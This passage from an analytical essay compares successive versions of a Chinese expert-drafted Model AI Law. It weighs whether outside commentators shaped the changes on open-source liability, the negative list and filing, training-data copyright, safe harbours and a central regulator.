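| Filing | All providers off the negative list, within ten working days of launch (Article 44) | Only providers off the list that have enough users |
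| Copyright in training data | A general duty to respect intellectual property (Article 14) | Statutory licensing and fair use |
| AI output | No rule on who may own it | Rules on protection and infringement |

Press reports don't reliably show which of these rules were new. MLex presented combining a negative list with record-keeping as the main proposal of version 2.0, but Article 23 of version 1.0 already did this. The economist Liu Gang told Global Times that version 2.0 proposed open-source communities, which were already in Article 16 of version 1.0.

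### Open-source models

In DigiChina's forum, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Qiheng Chen objected that version 1.0 "still lacks differential treatment of open-source models". He argued that this mattered because researchers who release such models may lack the resources to keep up with compliance requirements, and because open models put competitive pressure on dominant firms, which usually keep their best models proprietary.

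The text of 1.0 supports his account. Its only mention of open source was the promise in Article 16 to support "open-source development platforms, and open-source communities". Under Article 71, anyone who offered AI to the public was a provider, even without a commercial purpose. A researcher who gave a model away could therefore have had the same filing, audit and record-keeping duties as a company selling one.

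In version 2.0, people who provide AI free of charge and as open source could have their liability reduced or waived under certain conditions. Zhou's reason was that open-source work and other innovation needed a more relaxed policy environment. Chen had found this kind of separate treatment missing almost eight months earlier. The change only partly addresses his comment, because relief from liability doesn't remove the work of complying. Zhou didn't say what the conditions were, or whether open-source providers would be excused from audits.

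The team could have got the idea elsewhere. Chen expected the debate in China over open source to "continue", so the subject was already under discussion there. The rival 2024 Scholars' Draft came out a month before 2.0, and two of its drafters argued for a stronger rule in the Beihang roundtable. Zhang Linghan wanted the law to exempt free open-source AI, and Han Xuzhi wanted the law not to cover the act of providing it at all. Zhou's team chose conditional relief, so it evidently didn't copy their position.

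It is also uncertain whether the drafters had read Chen's comment, which was in English on an American university's website. Wang and colleagues, all listed as creators of version 3.0, cite an interview from the same website, but they last checked it months after 2.0 came out. Chen's comment matches the change in 2.0 well, and his influence is plausible, but no one on the team has confirmed it.

### The negative list

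In the forum, Jason Zhou and Mingli Shi both found the negative list too vague. Jason Zhou asked how the regulator would draw it up and how it would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. Shi found no detailed criteria in the bill and warned that a long or unclear list could hold back the technology, which the drafters wanted to avoid.

Article 23 listed two factors for the regulator to weigh, importance and potential harm, and Article 73 required it to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect. But almost any widely used system is important and could do harm if someone attacked it, so these factors would leave the regulator nearly free to decide what to list. Companies would be subject to that discretion for as long as they held a permit, since Article 29 required them to reapply whenever a technical improvement changed the risks.

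Version 2.0 changed a different part of the system, the filing duty for AI not on the list. It exempted providers below a user threshold and organisations that only did research and development. The threshold was the main change for companies. The research exemption and supervision after launch changed little, because Article 44 had already applied only to providers and let them file after launch.

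Zhou Hui's worry that unclear risk grades would disrupt companies' plans resembles Shi's concern about uncertainty. But Shi had asked what would be on the list, and the team responded by reducing the number of companies off the list that had to file, so her comment matches the change only weakly.

Akin Gump also reported, on the day of the launch, that 2.0 clearly separated permits from filing so that heavy compliance burdens would not affect business expectations. The sentence is almost the same as one in Zhou's essay, published the following month. Both probably come from material that the drafters issued at the launch, in which case the report is not independent support for Zhou's account.

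Zhou's account of 2.0 leaves several questions open:

- He gave no examples of AI that would be on the list, and no criteria beyond those in version 1.0.
- He didn't say how many users a provider would need before it had to file.
- He didn't explain how the new filing would fit with the algorithm registry that the Cyberspace Administration of China already ran. Wang and colleagues count more than 2,579 entries in that registry by August 2024, and Hunter Dorwart had warned in the forum about overlapping filings.

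The provisions on ethics reviews changed somewhat, with the regulator now to set up a committee of experts to study the ethics of AI and guide the reviews. This partly answers Jason Zhou's question about how the bill related to the existing reviews, although he had asked about their connection with the list.

### Training data and copyright

Article 10 of version 1.0 committed the state to exploring new intellectual property systems suited to AI, but did not specify what they would contain. Version 2.0 added some of that detail, with rules for training models and for what they produce.

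Zhou proposed both statutory licensing and fair use for AI training. Under a statutory licence, a developer may use a work without asking the owner but must pay. Fair use requires neither permission nor payment. Zhou didn't say which works or uses each rule would cover, though the difference is worth a great deal of money to publishers and AI companies. He also suggested reducing developers' duties to protect personal information while they build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. His stated aim was to secure the supply of data. For AI output, he wanted rules on protection and infringement so that innovators could keep the benefit of their work.

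None of the five commentators in DigiChina's forum had asked for copyright rules. The closest outside match for those rules is the Scholars' Draft by Zhang and colleagues, which already allowed developers to train on copyrighted material in most cases and protected content that people made with AI. A month is a short time for a group from twenty-one institutions to adopt a rival's idea, agree on the wording and announce the result, but it is possible.

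A common cause seems more likely. Cheng Ying, one of the rival drafters, wrote in the roundtable that companies wanted looser copyright restrictions because they could not get enough good Chinese data. She pointed to Japan's exemption for training data and to American court decisions that leaned towards fair use. Both teams could have heard the same complaints and looked at the same foreign examples. Zhou's team also had to carry out its own promise in Article 10.

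### Additions with no known outside source

Several other additions to 2.0 have no matching comment in the forum. Wang and colleagues list new duties for state bodies and platform operators, along with tax benefits for companies that invest in AI safety. In version 1.0, state bodies appeared mainly as early users of AI, and Article 22 encouraged them to run pilot projects. Wang and colleagues say the revisions respond to the industry's challenges, but they name no company or comment.

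Zhou's essay adds a proposal for special AI zones, whose host cities would have more freedom to govern the technology. Shenzhen's local AI regulations, which he mentioned earlier in the essay as an example of existing legislation, may have been a model. These changes fit his general reasons for a national law. He wanted it to remove obstacles to development and leave some room for mistakes in innovation, and he thought the existing rules ranked too low in the legal system to cover everything that needed regulation.

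### From 2.0 to 3.0

Zhou and colleagues' archive description of version 3.0 lists a "safe harbor" for generative AI among the main additions. A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The drafters said the purpose was to balance innovation with accountability, especially where it is hard to establish what caused the harm or where many parties contributed to it. The description doesn't give the conditions for this safe harbor.

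Cheng had recommended a safe harbour ten months before the Chinese release of 3.0. In her version, a provider would avoid liability by removing unlawful content after being notified of it. She argued that AI now passes through a long chain of data suppliers, model developers and distributors, and that the company at the end has little control over the result. The drafters' own reason for a safe harbour was similar. Zhou's essay appeared alongside hers in the same journal, so he very likely knew of her proposal. It is easier to see how she could have influenced the draft than how Chen's comment on open source could have.

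However, the team had been limiting liability since the beginning. Under Article 66 of version 1.0, a developer or provider could avoid damages by proving it was not at fault. Article 69 let companies with effective compliance systems avoid some penalties, and version 2.0 added protection for people who had carried out their duties diligently. A safe harbour is a natural next step from these rules, so the team could have arrived at it without Cheng's essay.

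The idea also appears in an opinion on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026. The Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) reports that the opinion includes a safe harbour based on notice. Providers don't have to predict and block every infringing output, but they must act once the rights holder notifies them. The court also allowed judges to clear some developers of free open-source code if they had disclosed its functions and risks. The commentary doesn't connect either rule with the Model AI Law.

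Version 3.0's support for small and medium-sized firms also partly matches Cheng's essay. She had asked for simpler filing, fewer details to register and easier access to regulatory testing for these firms. Version 3.0 instead helps them through tax incentives, third-party evaluation and incentives for open source. Version 2.0 had already exempted providers with few users from filing before her essay came out.

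The whistleblower protections and users' rights clauses, which the drafters also describe as new, extend earlier rules. Article 31 of version 1.0 gave people the right to report unlawful work on listed AI, but it did not protect employees from retaliation by their employers. Article 36 already let users demand an explanation when an AI product greatly affected their interests. No proposal in the forum or the roundtable matches the whistleblower rule. The users' rights clauses have an earlier parallel in the Scholars' Draft, which had a chapter on individual rights, including the right to refuse AI. The archive description explains both additions only as a sign of growing concern for fair procedures and a fair distribution of benefits.

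Version 3.0 also calls for a review of whether new and existing rules suit AI as the technology and its risks change. Dorwart had asked in 2023 how an AI law would fit with existing regulation, and Cheng had reported companies' complaints about duplicated assessments. A review could uncover such duplication, but its stated purpose is to keep rules up to date. Zhou had written in 2024 that the law should leave room for questions that nobody could yet settle, so the team's own thinking is enough to explain the provision.

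### The single regulator

The team kept its central regulator in version 2.0 despite doubts about whether one could work. Article 12 of version 1.0 had set up this regulator as the National AI Office. Chen pointed out that existing agencies already had authority over competition, privacy and the industries that use AI. He thought that before giving a new agency its own powers, the drafters had to identify the harms that existing laws could not address.

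Version 1.0 already included some of the explicit powers that Shi wanted for the office. Article 51 required the regulator to investigate unlawful activity, and Article 61 let it impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue in serious cases. The draft did less to set the limits she wanted on existing agencies, because Article 12 only required other departments to cooperate within their existing responsibilities.

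In 2024, Zhou defended the central regulator as a way to avoid duplicate supervision and said that version 2.0 set out its duties more systematically. One of the duties he listed, reporting on the development and governance of AI, was not in Article 51. He also used the Chinese saying about nine dragons governing the water, which Shi had quoted in the forum. The saying is a common expression for overlapping authority, so his use of it is weak evidence that he had read her comment. He mentioned no new limits on other agencies and didn't answer Chen's question about the harms that only a new regulator could address.

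The drafters had an alternative in the Scholars' Draft, which relied on coordination between regulators, and Cheng recommended leaving room for later reform of the agencies. The archive description of version 3.0 refers to "technically capable supervisory bodies" in the plural, which could mean one national office with local branches, as in Article 12, or several separate regulators.
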